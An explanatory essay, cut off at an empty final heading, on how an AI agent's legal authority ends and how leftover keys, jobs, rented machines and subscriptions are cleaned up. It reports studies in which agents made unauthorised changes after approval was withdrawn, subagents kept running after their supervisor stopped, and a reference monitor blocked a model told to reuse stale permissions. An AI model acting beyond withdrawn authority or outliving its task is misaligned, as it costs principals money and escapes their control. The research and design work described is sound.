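# Ending an AI Agent's Authority and Cleaning Up What It Leaves Behind

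## What an AI agent is given for a task and what it can leave behind

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions with tools on someone's behalf. It might run code, call another company's systems, place orders or sign up for services. It needs permission to act and some technical means of acting, and it often creates or acquires more while working, such as a new key, a timed job, a rented machine or a trial subscription. These things do not end with the task unless someone has arranged it, and they can keep working and costing money for as long as the systems that host them allow.

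Two sets of rules are relevant to ending an agent's authority. The law of agency governs people who act for others, including how their authority ends, what outsiders may still assume about it, and what the agent must hand back. Computer systems have separate rules for expiry, deletion and billing. Nothing coordinates the two, so a buyer can lose the authority to order stock and still have a working password hours later.

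### Principals, agents and third parties

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is the standard summary of the American law. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows assent for another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. No contract or payment is necessary. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, gives everyday examples, such as a manager who accepts a tenant for a building's owner, or a broker who sells land under a power of attorney while the owner travels. The tenant and the buyer are third parties, meaning people the agent deals with for the principal.

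An agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act that way. Instructions rarely spell out everything the principal wants. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant who is told at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, but whose boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask any questions. Overnight delivery costs $75, $100 or $150 depending on the carrier, and the assistant chooses the $150 option. They conclude that this choice was probably authorised because the matter was urgent and the boss had set no limit. AI agents depend heavily on this kind of implied authority because people tend to give them goals, such as "Move these records", that leave open whether to rent a machine for the job.

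Apparent authority is an agent's power to bind a principal when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. If a retailer tells a supplier that Ms Lee does its ordering, and later tells only Ms Lee to stop, the supplier may still be able to hold the retailer to her next order. Ms Lee's word alone that she had authority would not be enough. Desai and Riedl explain that if the rules favoured principals in every respect, principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the rest, and third parties could never rely on an agent.

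### Credentials, jobs, machines and subscriptions

In a computer system the nearest thing to a letter of authority is a credential, which is anything the system accepts as proof of permission. Several kinds matter here:

- An API key is a long string of characters that one program sends to another with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel for such requests.) Anyone who holds the key can usually use it, and many keys work until somebody deletes them.
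- An access token does a similar job for a short period, often minutes or hours, and often for a limited set of actions. A refresh token may come with it. The refresh token lasts longer, and a program can exchange it for new access tokens, so access can continue well past the expiry of any one of them.
- A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. It can hold permissions and keys of its own, and it remains when the program stops.

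A derived credential is one obtained by using another credential. For example, an AI agent may use its credential to request a token, then pass that token to a subagent, which is an agent it has appointed to do part of its task.

A valid credential is limited evidence of an AI agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry for AI agents, points out that current protocols can show that a system had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority behind the permission. *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a dispute in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had used customers' accounts, allegedly while passing for an ordinary human visitor.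 At an early stage of the case, the trial court rejected the argument that the agent necessarily inherits the customer's permission to use the site. An injunction in the case is on hold pending appeal, so the point is unsettled, but an agent may need the platform's permission as well as its principal's authority.

An agent can also leave behind scheduled jobs, cloud resources and subscriptions. A scheduled job is an instruction to run a program at set times without further prompting. Cloud resources are computing facilities rented from a provider, such as a machine charged by the hour or a disk charged by the month. A subscription is a contract that renews and charges a stored payment method until somebody cancels it. Any of these, like a key or a file store, becomes an orphaned resource if it stays active after the task it was set up for and nobody is looking after it.

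Tracing such things back to one agent can be hard. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece that also promotes a compliance vendor, gives the example of a token that an agent shares with two other automations. Nobody can tell which permissions were the agent's and which belong to programs still in use. The piece includes no measurements, though surveys of lingering access exist. The mechanism is plausible and explains why deleting an agent from a dashboard may leave most of its access in place.

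### Whether a program can be an agent in law

The legal definition of agency requires two persons, each of which must be a human being, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Software is none of these. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the Restatement's official commentary, which states that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an ..." and classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kleinberger agrees and calls the statutory phrase "electronic agent" an oxymoron in agency terms. The underlying reason, according to Desai and Riedl, is that agency rests on mutual consent, which software cannot give.

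Powell thinks the commentary is out of date. It describes the position "at present", and its drafters had in mind programs that merely followed fixed instructions, whereas autonomous systems respond to situations nobody anticipated. He proposes that agency law recognise such systems as persons, or at least let them act through a company they control. Blycha and colleagues report that no AI system yet has legal personhood. The nearest exceptions are certain blockchain-run organisations in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, where the law recognises the organisation but not the software inside it.

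This leaves two workable ways of thinking about an AI agent's acts.

The instrument view treats the AI agent as a tool and its acts as the principal's own. Legislation on electronic contracts mostly fits this view. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as Baker McKenzie summarises it, no one may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, part of the state's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, that Act's definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover automated procurement and online subscription sign-ups.

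The United Nations body for trade law, UNCITRAL, has drafted a more explicit rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. The parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution. The text was adopted in July 2024 and covers AI and dealings between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The phrase "for that purpose" leaves room for argument about a program that keeps running after its purpose has passed.

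Tribunals have been unreceptive to the idea that software is responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong statement about a discount and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Baker McKenzie reports that California has since barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still make arguments about causation and foreseeability.

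The instrument view makes it fairly clear who is bound, but it is much less useful for deciding what happens when an agent's work ends. A tool has no authority that could be withdrawn, cannot receive notice in the legal sense, and owes nobody an account of what it holds, so those duties have to fall on a person.

The second view applies agency law by analogy. Desai and Riedl treat that law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software design to meet it, because the threat of liability does not deter a program as it may deter a human agent. Some of the law's concepts have to be adapted. Actual authority, for example, depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and the obvious substitute is what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have understood. Kleinberger's advice about human agents is also useful here. He recommends asking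 whether X is Y's agent for the purposes of a particular consequence, never simply whether X is Y's agent. A court or a contract could then use the rules that protect third parties without assuming that software owes anyone loyalty.

The analogy to agency law has critics. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that, given how AI agents are built and used, today's agency law lacks the tools to reason about them properly. *AI agent agency* warns that consumers may take the comparison literally and assume that the software is bound to be loyal to them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that the discussion relies on common law and leaves out civil-law and other legal systems. These are good reasons to use the analogy with care, but they do not supply another set of rules for how delegated power ends, and the instrument view has few of its own.

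The dispute about personhood matters less for leftovers, because a nightly job or a stored key is ordinary software or data, with no model choosing what to do. Any difficult judgement came earlier, when the AI agent decided to create the job or key.

### Where the deployer fits

The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the AI agent. A company that runs one for its own business is both deployer and principal. Often, though, the deployer is a software firm that offers the agent as a service, and then the law of agency may apply directly rather than by analogy. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) tells developers that the software cannot be a legal agent, but the company offering it might be. The company is an agent only if it has in fact agreed to act for the customer and under the customer's control. A disclaimer of agency in the terms of service would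 not settle the matter, because courts look at the actual relationship, as Kleinberger explains for contracts generally.

There may be more than two candidates for responsibility. *AI Agents are not ready* lists trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users among those who shape what an AI agent does. One scholar cited in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* would treat the developer and deployer as joint principals. The deployer matters in practice for cleanup because it may be the only party with a record of what the agent created.

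### An invented example: the retailer's Friday deadline

The following case is invented. A retailer has an AI agent move its stock records to a new database and reorder goods from one supplier until Friday at 17:00. The retailer runs the agent itself, so it is both principal and deployer. The third parties are the supplier, a cloud provider and the seller of a software tool. The agent finishes the move on time and leaves behind:

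- (a) a key to the supplier's ordering system, with no expiry date;
- (b) a scheduled job that reorders low stock at 02:00 each night;
- (c) a rented machine at $0.80 an hour, with a 500 GB disk at $50 a month;
- (d) a 14-day trial of the software tool, begun that Friday, that converts to a subscription at $49 a month;
- (e) a subagent holding a 60-minute access token issued at 16:50.

An agent can do all of this without malfunctioning. Renting a machine to move a database seems a reasonable step towards a stated goal. The trial is more doubtful, and a nightly job that runs indefinitely is hard to reconcile with an instruction that had an end date.

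Suppose the job places an order at 02:00 on Saturday, nine hours after the deadline. Under the instrument view, the order is presumptively the retailer's own because its tool placed it. Under the agency analogy, actual authority ended at 17:00 on Friday, and the supplier must show that it reasonably believed the authority continued. The retailer may well have to pay either way. The two views treat the case differently if the supplier knew about the deadline. That knowledge would normally defeat apparent authority, but a rule that simply attributes a tool's acts to its user doesn't obviously take it into account, so the retailer would have to rely on another part of contract law, perhaps the rules on mistake.

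The example also shows that "the task is over" can refer to four separate events: the end of authority, access, effects and costs. Under the instruction, authority to reorder ends at 17:00 on Friday, but the subagent's token works until 17:50 and the supplier's key works until somebody disables it. People use "revocation" both for withdrawing authority and for making a credential invalid, which makes this gap easier to miss. Effects can outlast access. If the retailer disables the key on Saturday morning, the order that the supplier accepted at 02:00 may already be on a lorry. Costs depend on the terms of each contract. The machine adds $19.20 a day whether or not anyone uses it, and the trial costs nothing until it converts two weeks later. The key costs nothing to keep, so the retailer will not find it by checking its bills for leftovers.

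## When an agent's authority ends

Sections 3.06 to 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement list the ways actual authority can end, mainly agreement, changed circumstances, revocation, renunciation, death or dissolution, and loss of capacity. The rules differ mostly in who must know about an event before it ends the authority. They apply only between principal and agent, and apparent authority may continue after actual authority ends.

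### The legal grounds one by one

The simplest ground for ending an agent's authority is agreement. If the principal and agent agreed on an end date, such as the retailer's Friday deadline, or on a defined job, the authority ends on that date or when the job is done. Nobody needs to send notice, because the agent has known the limit from the start.

Authority also ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If an agent told to hire a marquee for a wedding learns that the couple have called it off, the authority ends even though nobody withdrew it. The word "should" makes the test objective, so an agent cannot keep authority by ignoring the obvious. DeMott (2015), who was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, explains the reasoning in *Defining agency and its scope*. She describes an agent as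 an extension of the principal who must read instructions as the principal would wish at the time the agent decides how to act. A principal's private change of mind does not end the authority because, as she adds, consent, once expressed, stays in the background and can bind the principal to later deals that the principal would by then prefer to avoid.

A principal can revoke an agent's authority, or the agent can renounce it, by telling the other party. The authority ends when the other party has notice. This holds "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. A principal who promised authority for a year can still withdraw it before the year ends, but may owe damages for breaking the promise.

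An individual agent's death ends the authority at once, while an individual principal's death ends it only when the agent has notice. If the principal or agent is an organisation, authority ends when that organisation ceases to exist, starts a process that will end its existence, or has its powers suspended, unless other law provides otherwise. The text does not require notice in these cases, so an agent can lose its authority through a dissolution it does not know about.

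If an individual principal loses the capacity to make a decision, the agent keeps its authority over that decision until it has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. A written instrument can let the authority continue through the incapacity, or begin when the principal loses capacity. If an organisation loses the legal capacity to do something, its agent's authority to do it simply ends.

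Statutes can add grounds or change the notice rules. For example, the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency* ends an agency when its term expires, when its subject no longer exists, or when the agent dies, renounces or becomes incapable. In each case, the agency ends only "as to every person having notice", so even an expired term may not end it for someone who did not know of the expiry.

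Someone who grants a power as security normally cannot revoke it. Such a power looks like an agent's authority, but it exists to protect its holder or somebody else. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell the borrower's machinery if the loan goes unpaid. The borrower cannot cancel this power by objecting, and it survives the borrower's incapacity. It ends when the borrower repays the debt, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it benefits gives it up. A power that secures only duties arising from the agency relationship itself does not count, so an agent cannot make its own authority irrevocable by pointing to an unpaid fee. Anyone cleaning up after an AI agent should check for powers given as security, because a financing company's access to the retailer's accounts might be mistaken for something the agent left behind.

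The official text has no separate rule for ending a subagent's authority, but the general rules give a workable answer. A subagent is an agent of both the agent who appointed it and the original principal, so either can revoke its authority by telling it. If the subagent learns that the appointing agent has lost its own authority, it should usually conclude that the principal no longer wants it to act either. Until then, it may still reasonably believe that it has authority. This is a problem for software, because a subagent may run for a long time without anyone telling it about the change.

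### Events that an AI agent can meet

The table matches each ground with events in an AI agent's operation. Some of the matches are loose, because software does not die or lose capacity in the legal sense.

| Event | Nearest legal ground | What a system can detect | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline passed | Agreement | The time | Very little, if the deadline was exact |
| Budget spent | Agreement | A running total | Payments whose outcome is unknown |
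| Goal reached | Agreement (completion) | A test, if somebody defined one beforehand | Whether a loosely worded goal is met |
| User gone silent | Changed circumstances | Time since last contact | Whether silence means trust or loss of interest |
| Owner departed | Changed circumstances, or death if the owner was the principal | A change in the staff directory | Whether the employer still wants the task |
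| Company dissolved | Dissolution | An entry in a company register, if anything checks it | What the law still allows during winding up |
| Process crashed | Death of the agent, loosely | Loss of a regular status signal | Whether to restart, and what the subagents should do |

Deadlines are easy for a computer to detect, but a credential's expiry date is a poor substitute for the end of the task, because the credential can outlive the task or expire halfway through it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that was once valid but has become stale or excessive. The paper recommends tracking the task's lifetime separately from the credential's, along with the time of approval and the number of actions already taken. It also warns that constant requests for fresh approval wear people down until they grant broad, permanent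 permission.

A budget is harder to enforce when several agents share it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that may each buy one item. Each can stay within its own limit while together they break the limit for the whole task. Retries can also break the limit, because a purchase that appeared to time out may have gone through. The paper proposes that the system check the allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step before each purchase, and count a purchase with an unknown outcome as possibly made.

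*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how subagents can keep running unmonitored after someone terminates the supervisor agent that launched them. It recommends passing the stop signal to the subagents automatically.

It is much harder to detect whether a goal has been reached, and most current software leaves that judgment to the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue. The frameworks were chosen for coverage rather than sampled, so the results give no precise proportions. In OpenAI's framework, for instance, a run finishes when the model produces text of the expected type and requests no further tool calls. Others wait for the model to call a special "finished" tool. Many add a cap on turns or spending, which the paper rightly treats as a backstop, since reaching the cap is no evidence that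 the work is complete.

Models can stop too late or too early. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "termination miss" as any reasoning or tool call after the agent has given its final answer, and premature termination as stopping before the end conditions are met. For unclear cases, *SHIELDA* (2025) recommends that the agent delay stopping, evaluate again or refer the question to a supervisor. That is sensible for unfinished work, but it prolongs the problem if the agent keeps all its permissions while it waits.

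*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter approach that takes the decision to stop away from the agent. The agent submits a certificate of completion, and a separate program with fixed rules checks it against a task contract and a log that nobody can alter. This check can establish that the required steps happened, but not whether the user still wants the result. The paper's benchmark has 48 tasks and eight kinds of termination fault.

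Revocation should be the easy case because somebody has made a clear decision, but the agent has to know about it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to a service. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those facts. When the owner sent no notice, four of the models each made an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 of 36 runs, and the fifth, Fable, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider answered. When the owner sent a notice, Sonnet and Fable made no unauthorised changes, GPT made one, Gemma made 10 and Qwen made 15. Qwen had issued 12 of its 15 before a notice could arrive.

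A third arrangement gave the models a tool for checking the current status. GPT used it after the status changed in 34 of 36 runs and made only two unauthorised changes. Sonnet's unauthorised changes fell from 30 to 22, and the totals for the other three models changed little. Letting models check the status is therefore a weak substitute for sending it to them.

These results fit the legal rule rather well. A human agent who has no notice of a revocation keeps actual authority, so the fault in many of the silent runs would lie with an owner who withdrew approval and told nobody. In 14 other silent runs, though, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, and GPT, the best of the four models with complete results, still went ahead in eight. A human agent who did the same might well fail the "should reasonably conclude" test. The experiment ran on local test services, so its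 percentages are weak evidence of failure rates in real businesses.

### A hard case: the job that still seems useful

Suppose the retailer's agent has also set up a job that compares the old and new stock databases every hour. The move finishes on Friday afternoon, before the 17:00 deadline. The job still finds an occasional mismatch, and it runs on the rented machine at $0.80 an hour. Does the agent still have authority to keep it running?

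The legal test concerns the retailer's assent, so the job's usefulness alone doesn't settle whether the agent may keep running it. There is a fair argument for continuing, because anyone competent who moves records checks the copy, and mismatches suggest that the move isn't complete. But the instruction had an end date, the retailer doesn't know that the job exists, and the machine will have cost another $51.20 by 9:00 on Monday. A reasonable agent would probably conclude that the retailer wanted checks until the copy was verified or the deadline passed, whichever came first, and had not agreed to open-ended monitoring.

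The agent can ask before the deadline, which is much better than guessing. If no one answers, the better default is to let the job stop and report the mismatches. A job stopped by mistake can usually be restarted, whereas one that wrongly continues may run unnoticed for months. The default would be different if stopping could cause serious loss. That case raises the separate question of emergency powers.

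Most of the difficulty here comes from the vague instruction. If the retailer had written "check hourly until 24 hours pass without a mismatch, or until Friday at 17:00, whichever comes first", a program could have applied the limit without inferring what the retailer wanted.

### Tying permission to a purpose

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that applies this principle to coding agents. PORTICO is a reference monitor, a program that sits between the model and its tools and allows or blocks each tool call. A task contract, written in advance, lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may ask for later, what it may never have, and which events end a temporary permission.

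The paper's main example is a task to carry a timeout setting from one file of a program, the API file, into another, the serialization file. It runs as follows:

1. At the start, the agent can use only the API file, its test and the program that runs the test.
2. The agent tries to read some packaging notes. The monitor refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. The agent asks for the serialization file. The contract allows this request, so the monitor issues a grant in the form of handles. A handle is a reference that works only for one task, one resource, one kind of action and one period.
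4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. The relevant tests pass. The contract names this as a closing condition, so the monitor ends the grant and removes the handles from the agent's options.
6. The agent tries an old handle again. The monitor refuses it as stale before anything happens to the file.

The monitor permits a call only if no general prohibition applies, the current phase of the task allows it, and either a starting permission or a live grant covers it. In the paper's notation, V<sub>t</sub> is the set of permissions that the agent can use at turn t. If the monitor processes the closing event for permission α by turn c, then α ∉ V<sub>t</sub> for every t ≥ c. The agent then needs a new grant to regain access to the same file.

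The model's statements cannot close or extend a grant. If the model writes that a subgoal is complete, the monitor only logs the claim. A test launched by the monitor, a signal from the workflow software, or an authenticated decision by a person can close the grant. This avoids the weakness of frameworks that rely on the model to announce that it has finished.

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same turns, but never withdrew them. Each system completed all 10 of its runs and stayed within scope before closure. Afterwards, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse the old permission, while the comparator permitted all 10. In six further cases, covering file changes, version-control changes and network access, a live model was instructed to misuse an old handle. PORTICO blocked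 all six attempts and the comparator allowed them.

The comparator had no mechanism for refusing the attempts, which makes the clean split less impressive. The experiment shows that the closing mechanism works as designed and did not reduce the number of completed tasks in those ten runs. It does not measure how often agents would misuse old permissions if nothing stopped them, and the paper acknowledges the same limit in its follow-up tests. A third system in the study also blocked all six attempts, even though it showed the model more possible actions. The protection therefore comes from checking the handle when it is used, and hiding it from the model is secondary.

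PORTICO completed fewer tasks than the alternatives in two other tests. On a larger set of small coding tasks, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of contract and model, it succeeded in 31, while a version that never revoked permissions succeeded in all 42. The paper attributes this gap to contracts that closed too early, contracts with no trusted way to reopen a permission, and models that failed to ask for a new grant. An incomplete task is easier to notice than a stale permission.

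PORTICO relies on the person who writes the contract to foresee which files the task will need and what will count as finished. If the contract allows the wrong file, the monitor will allow it too. The study did not measure how long good contracts take to write. Every call must also pass through the monitor, so a command that reaches the network by another route goes unchecked. The tests used mostly small, controlled tasks. In 14 tasks on real software projects, every system did equally well, so those results show that PORTICO can run on such projects but give little evidence that it works better than the other systems.

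PORTICO also doesn't resolve what happens to effects that outlast an agent's access. If the agent used a live grant to create an hourly job on another company's server, the job would keep running after the handle went stale.

### A contractual revocation instrument

PORTICO works inside one deployer's system, but Blycha and colleagues want revocation to have legal effect across several organisations. Their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) includes a "legal kill switch". The parties agree in advance on a revocation instrument, which is a contract paired with code, and on the events that trigger it. The triggers include a breach, the expiry of a governing contract, a change in someone's legal status, an order from a competent authority, an instruction from the principal, and the agent copying itself without registration.

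When a trigger occurs, the system that administers the contracts sends the revocation to a legal interlock, a checkpoint that must approve each of the agent's governed actions. The interlock then refuses any further governed actions. The revocation also invalidates every credential derived from the agent's own, so subagents lose their authority without separate instructions. Other parties' interlocks refuse the agent once the revocation reaches them. The system records the legal end of authority and the technical stop as two timestamped events. In a dispute, this record would show exactly how long the agent kept running after its authority ended.

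AULA also covers users who go silent and owners who leave. A "call-home" clause can require regular contact, and an agent that is out of contact with its principal for longer than the clause permits loses its authority. Both sides accept this time limit beforehand, so no one has to work out what silence means. *Delegation Rights* (2026) supports the same general approach for agents that act inside a user's account. It argues that authority should cover one specific task, and that revoking it should invalidate credentials and stop pending automated work without closing the account.

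AULA enforces any agreed notice or remedy period before a revocation takes effect, but under section 3.10 of the Restatement a principal can end an agent's actual authority at any time, despite a contrary agreement. If a contract imposed a seven-day notice period on the principal's own instruction to stop, the system might treat the agent as authorised for a week after its authority had ended in law. Parties could avoid this by applying such periods only to breaches and letting the principal's instruction take effect immediately. The listed triggers also leave out completion of the task, so the parties would have to write that into the contract themselves, which takes the same foresight that PORTICO requires.

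Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Participants who never register can operate outside the scheme, and registered ones can only refuse to deal with them. The chain of derived credentials depends on the software that launches subagents. A subagent started another way has no derived credential to invalidate, so revocation does not affect it, although registered parties should refuse to deal with it. Notice to people outside the contracts would need legislation. The design also has no formal threat model yet to specify which attacks it should withstand and on what assumptions. Simulations are under way, but there are no quantitative results, so the claim that AULA prevents unauthorised subagents "by construction" still describes a design goal.

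## Authority that third parties may still rely on

Under section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the end of actual authority "does not by itself end any apparent authority held by an agent". Apparent authority ends when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. Suppose a retailer's agent loses its authority to order stock on Friday, but its account with the supplier is still open, its key still works, and a week of orders has gone through without complaint. The agent can still bind the retailer on Saturday, or months later, if the supplier has had no reason to suspect a change.

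### Why the rule exists and where it stops

Kixmiller and Spencer's old casebook *Business Law* describes a dispute from South Chicago. A Mrs Meeker sold a building lot by instalments to a man named Mannia. Her estate agents employed a Polish-speaking collector called Liebner, and most people in the Polish settlement where she owned land knew he worked for them. The firm discharged him around 1 September 1891 but told nobody, and on 23 September Mannia paid Liebner $200. Mrs Meeker argued that the payment did not count and tried to forfeit the contract. The court held that the payment counted and that Mannia could have the land. Kixmiller and Spencer reason that it would be unfair to let a principal who has openly given someone authority withdraw it in secret.

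The rule also puts the burden on whoever can bear it most easily. The firm knew that Liebner had gone and could have told its customers once, whereas each customer would have had to check his position before every payment. Checking is harder still with a large organisation. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, part of an intergovernmental institute's model rules for international contracts, notes in its comments that outsiders may struggle to find out who in a company has actual authority. Barnes and Oldham's *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority* traces the doctrine to a period when British merchants depended on distant agents and news travelled slowly.

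Lawyers disagree about the theory behind the rule. One school bases it on estoppel, which stops people from denying something they led others to believe. Barnes and Oldham argue instead that it grew out of the objective approach to contracts, in which courts ask what a reasonable person would have understood. The choice of theory affects how late a principal can back out. Estoppel normally protects only people who have acted on the belief to their detriment, such as a supplier that has already shipped the goods. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority does not require this, and a separate section, 2.05, covers estoppel. American courts do not always separate the two doctrines. A model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires detrimental reliance for "apparent agency" (*4.6 Apparent Agency*, 2025). *The Double Doctrine Agent* (Wade, 2007) describes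 the courts' use of these overlapping doctrines as inconsistent and confusing.

The main limit is that the third party's belief must be traceable to the principal. According to the Ninth Circuit's instruction, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Without this limit, any impostor could bind a company by claiming to work for it.

A principal can create the appearance of authority without saying anything. The Restatement's commentary, which Wade quotes, defines a manifestation as observable conduct that expresses meaning. Silence can be enough if a reasonable person would have spoken up to correct the impression. UNIDROIT gives the example of a finance chief who repeatedly makes deals with a bank without authority while the board lets it happen. When one deal turns out badly, the board cannot then object that he had no authority. A retailer that pays for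 automated orders week after week is in much the same position.

### Who had to receive notice under the older rules

Williston explains in *The Law Of Contracts* that, under earlier American law, a principal who ended an agent's authority had to give direct notice to everyone who had dealt with the agent. A published notice was enough for people who knew of the agency but had never used it, because the principal could not write to all of them. If the agent had authority for only a single act, doing the act ended the authority and the principal did not have to notify anyone.

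Kixmiller and Spencer illustrate the first two groups with a grocery company that dismisses its collector and tells nobody. Mrs Brown has paid him regularly for a year. Mrs Jones has never paid him but knows that he collects for the company. Both pay him after his dismissal, and he runs off with the money. The company cannot make either woman pay again. A newspaper notice might have protected it against Mrs Jones, but it would have had to notify Mrs Brown directly.

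The single-act exception reflects a distinction Justice Buller drew in *Fenn v Harrison* (1790), which Barnes and Oldham discuss. A general agent's acts bound the principal, but an agent appointed for a particular purpose could not bind the principal by exceeding a limited power, since that would let one person bind another without consent.

People often start an AI agent for a single task, but this exception gives little protection if the third party cannot see that limit. A supplier that receives a reusable key and an order cannot tell that the retailer wanted only one purchase. Section 3.11 drops the categories and requires only that the third party's belief be reasonable, so a limit that the retailer kept to itself would probably not help. The older categories are still a useful guide to what is reasonable, and direct notice to regular trading partners remains the safest course.

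The older law protected third parties less when a principal died or went bankrupt. Williston reports that the principal's death seemed to revoke the agent's power even if neither the agent nor the third party knew of it, although several courts softened the rule. The principal's bankruptcy apparently had the same effect. Under the Restatement, an individual principal's death ends actual authority only when the agent has notice of it, and the termination also takes effect against a third party who has notice of the death.

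### UNIDROIT and the German Civil Code

Article 2.2.10(1) of the UNIDROIT Principles reaches nearly the same result as section 3.11 with a simpler rule. The end of an agent's authority, on any ground, does not affect a third party unless the third party "knew or ought to have known of it". The same protection applies, with suitable changes, when the principal only narrows the agent's authority. The later edition, UNIDROIT (2016), keeps the article's wording.

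UNIDROIT's two illustrations show what counts as notice. In the first, a company opens a branch and advertises in the local newspaper that its managing director has full authority. A similar notice in the same newspaper is enough to tell local customers that the authority has ended. In the second, a retailer has repeatedly ordered goods through a sales representative, whose authority then ends because the principal goes bankrupt. The official publicity for the bankruptcy is not enough to give the retailer notice. Similarly, a company that removes an AI agent from a public register should not assume that its regular suppliers have had notice.

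German law is more formal. The German Civil Code ties the way authority ends, as far as outsiders are concerned, to the way the principal announced it:

- If the principal told a third party directly about the authority, it remains in force for that third party until the principal notifies them that it has ended (section 170).
- If the principal announced the authority by a separate notice or by publication, it continues until the principal revokes the announcement in the same manner (section 171).
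- If the principal gave the agent a letter of authorisation and the agent showed it to a third party, the authority continues until the agent returns the letter or the principal has it declared invalid (section 172).

Section 173 removes this protection from anyone who, at the time of the transaction, knew or ought to have known that the authority had ended. Once the authority expires, the agent must return the letter and cannot keep it, for example to press for payment (section 175). If the letter is missing, the principal can publish a declaration of invalidity, but the declaration takes effect only one month after it last appears in the official newspapers (section 176). A job that orders stock nightly could place about 30 orders in that month. A principal in a hurry would do better to tell each supplier directly and rely on section 173.

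### A letter of authority and a working key

A live key resembles the German letter in some ways. The principal gives it to the agent, the agent presents it to a third party, and the third party deals with the agent without contacting the principal. Both can outlast the authority behind them. The principal has an obvious way to stop further use, so leaving a key active for months, while knowing that the supplier fills every order placed with it, could count as staying silent when a reasonable person would speak up.

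A key differs from a letter of authorisation, however. The principal writes the letter, which normally identifies the agent and describes what the agent may do, whereas in the example the supplier's own system generated the key. An order sent with the key shows the supplier that the sender has access to the account, but not whether the retailer still wants this program to order stock. A thief with a copy could send the same key. Returning the key also achieves little, because the agent or its subagents may have other copies. The equivalent of returning the letter is to invalidate the key.

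The better view is that a working key proves only access, and that evidence of the agent's authority must come from the principal's conduct around the key. If the retailer's purchasing manager opened the account, asked for a key for automated ordering and paid the invoices, the supplier has good grounds to believe the agent was authorized. If the AI agent opened the account itself and nobody at the retailer dealt with the supplier, that belief rests only on the agent's own acts.

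Section 170 of the German Civil Code fits the retailer's key better than section 172 does. Section 167, as translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), lets a principal grant authority by a declaration to the agent or to the third party. The purchasing manager's request for a key looks like a declaration to the supplier. Applied by analogy, section 170 would keep the agent's authority in force for the supplier until the retailer notified the supplier, whatever the retailer had done to the agent internally.

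Some credentials are much more like a letter. Suppose the retailer's identity system issued a signed token that named the program, limited it to stock orders and expired at 17:00 on Friday. The token would contain a statement by the retailer, and a supplier that could read it could not reasonably rely on it at 02:00 on Saturday. Its legal weight would depend much more on who issued it and what it contained than on a computer having accepted it.

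The guide to UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2025) describes a different approach in article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. That article can entitle a recipient to rely on a message as if the named sender had sent it, even after proof that an unauthorised person did. The guide acknowledges that the article allocates risk between the parties. A similar rule could make the retailer pay for orders placed with its key without treating the key as a statement about anyone's authority.

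### Whose belief counts when a machine takes the order

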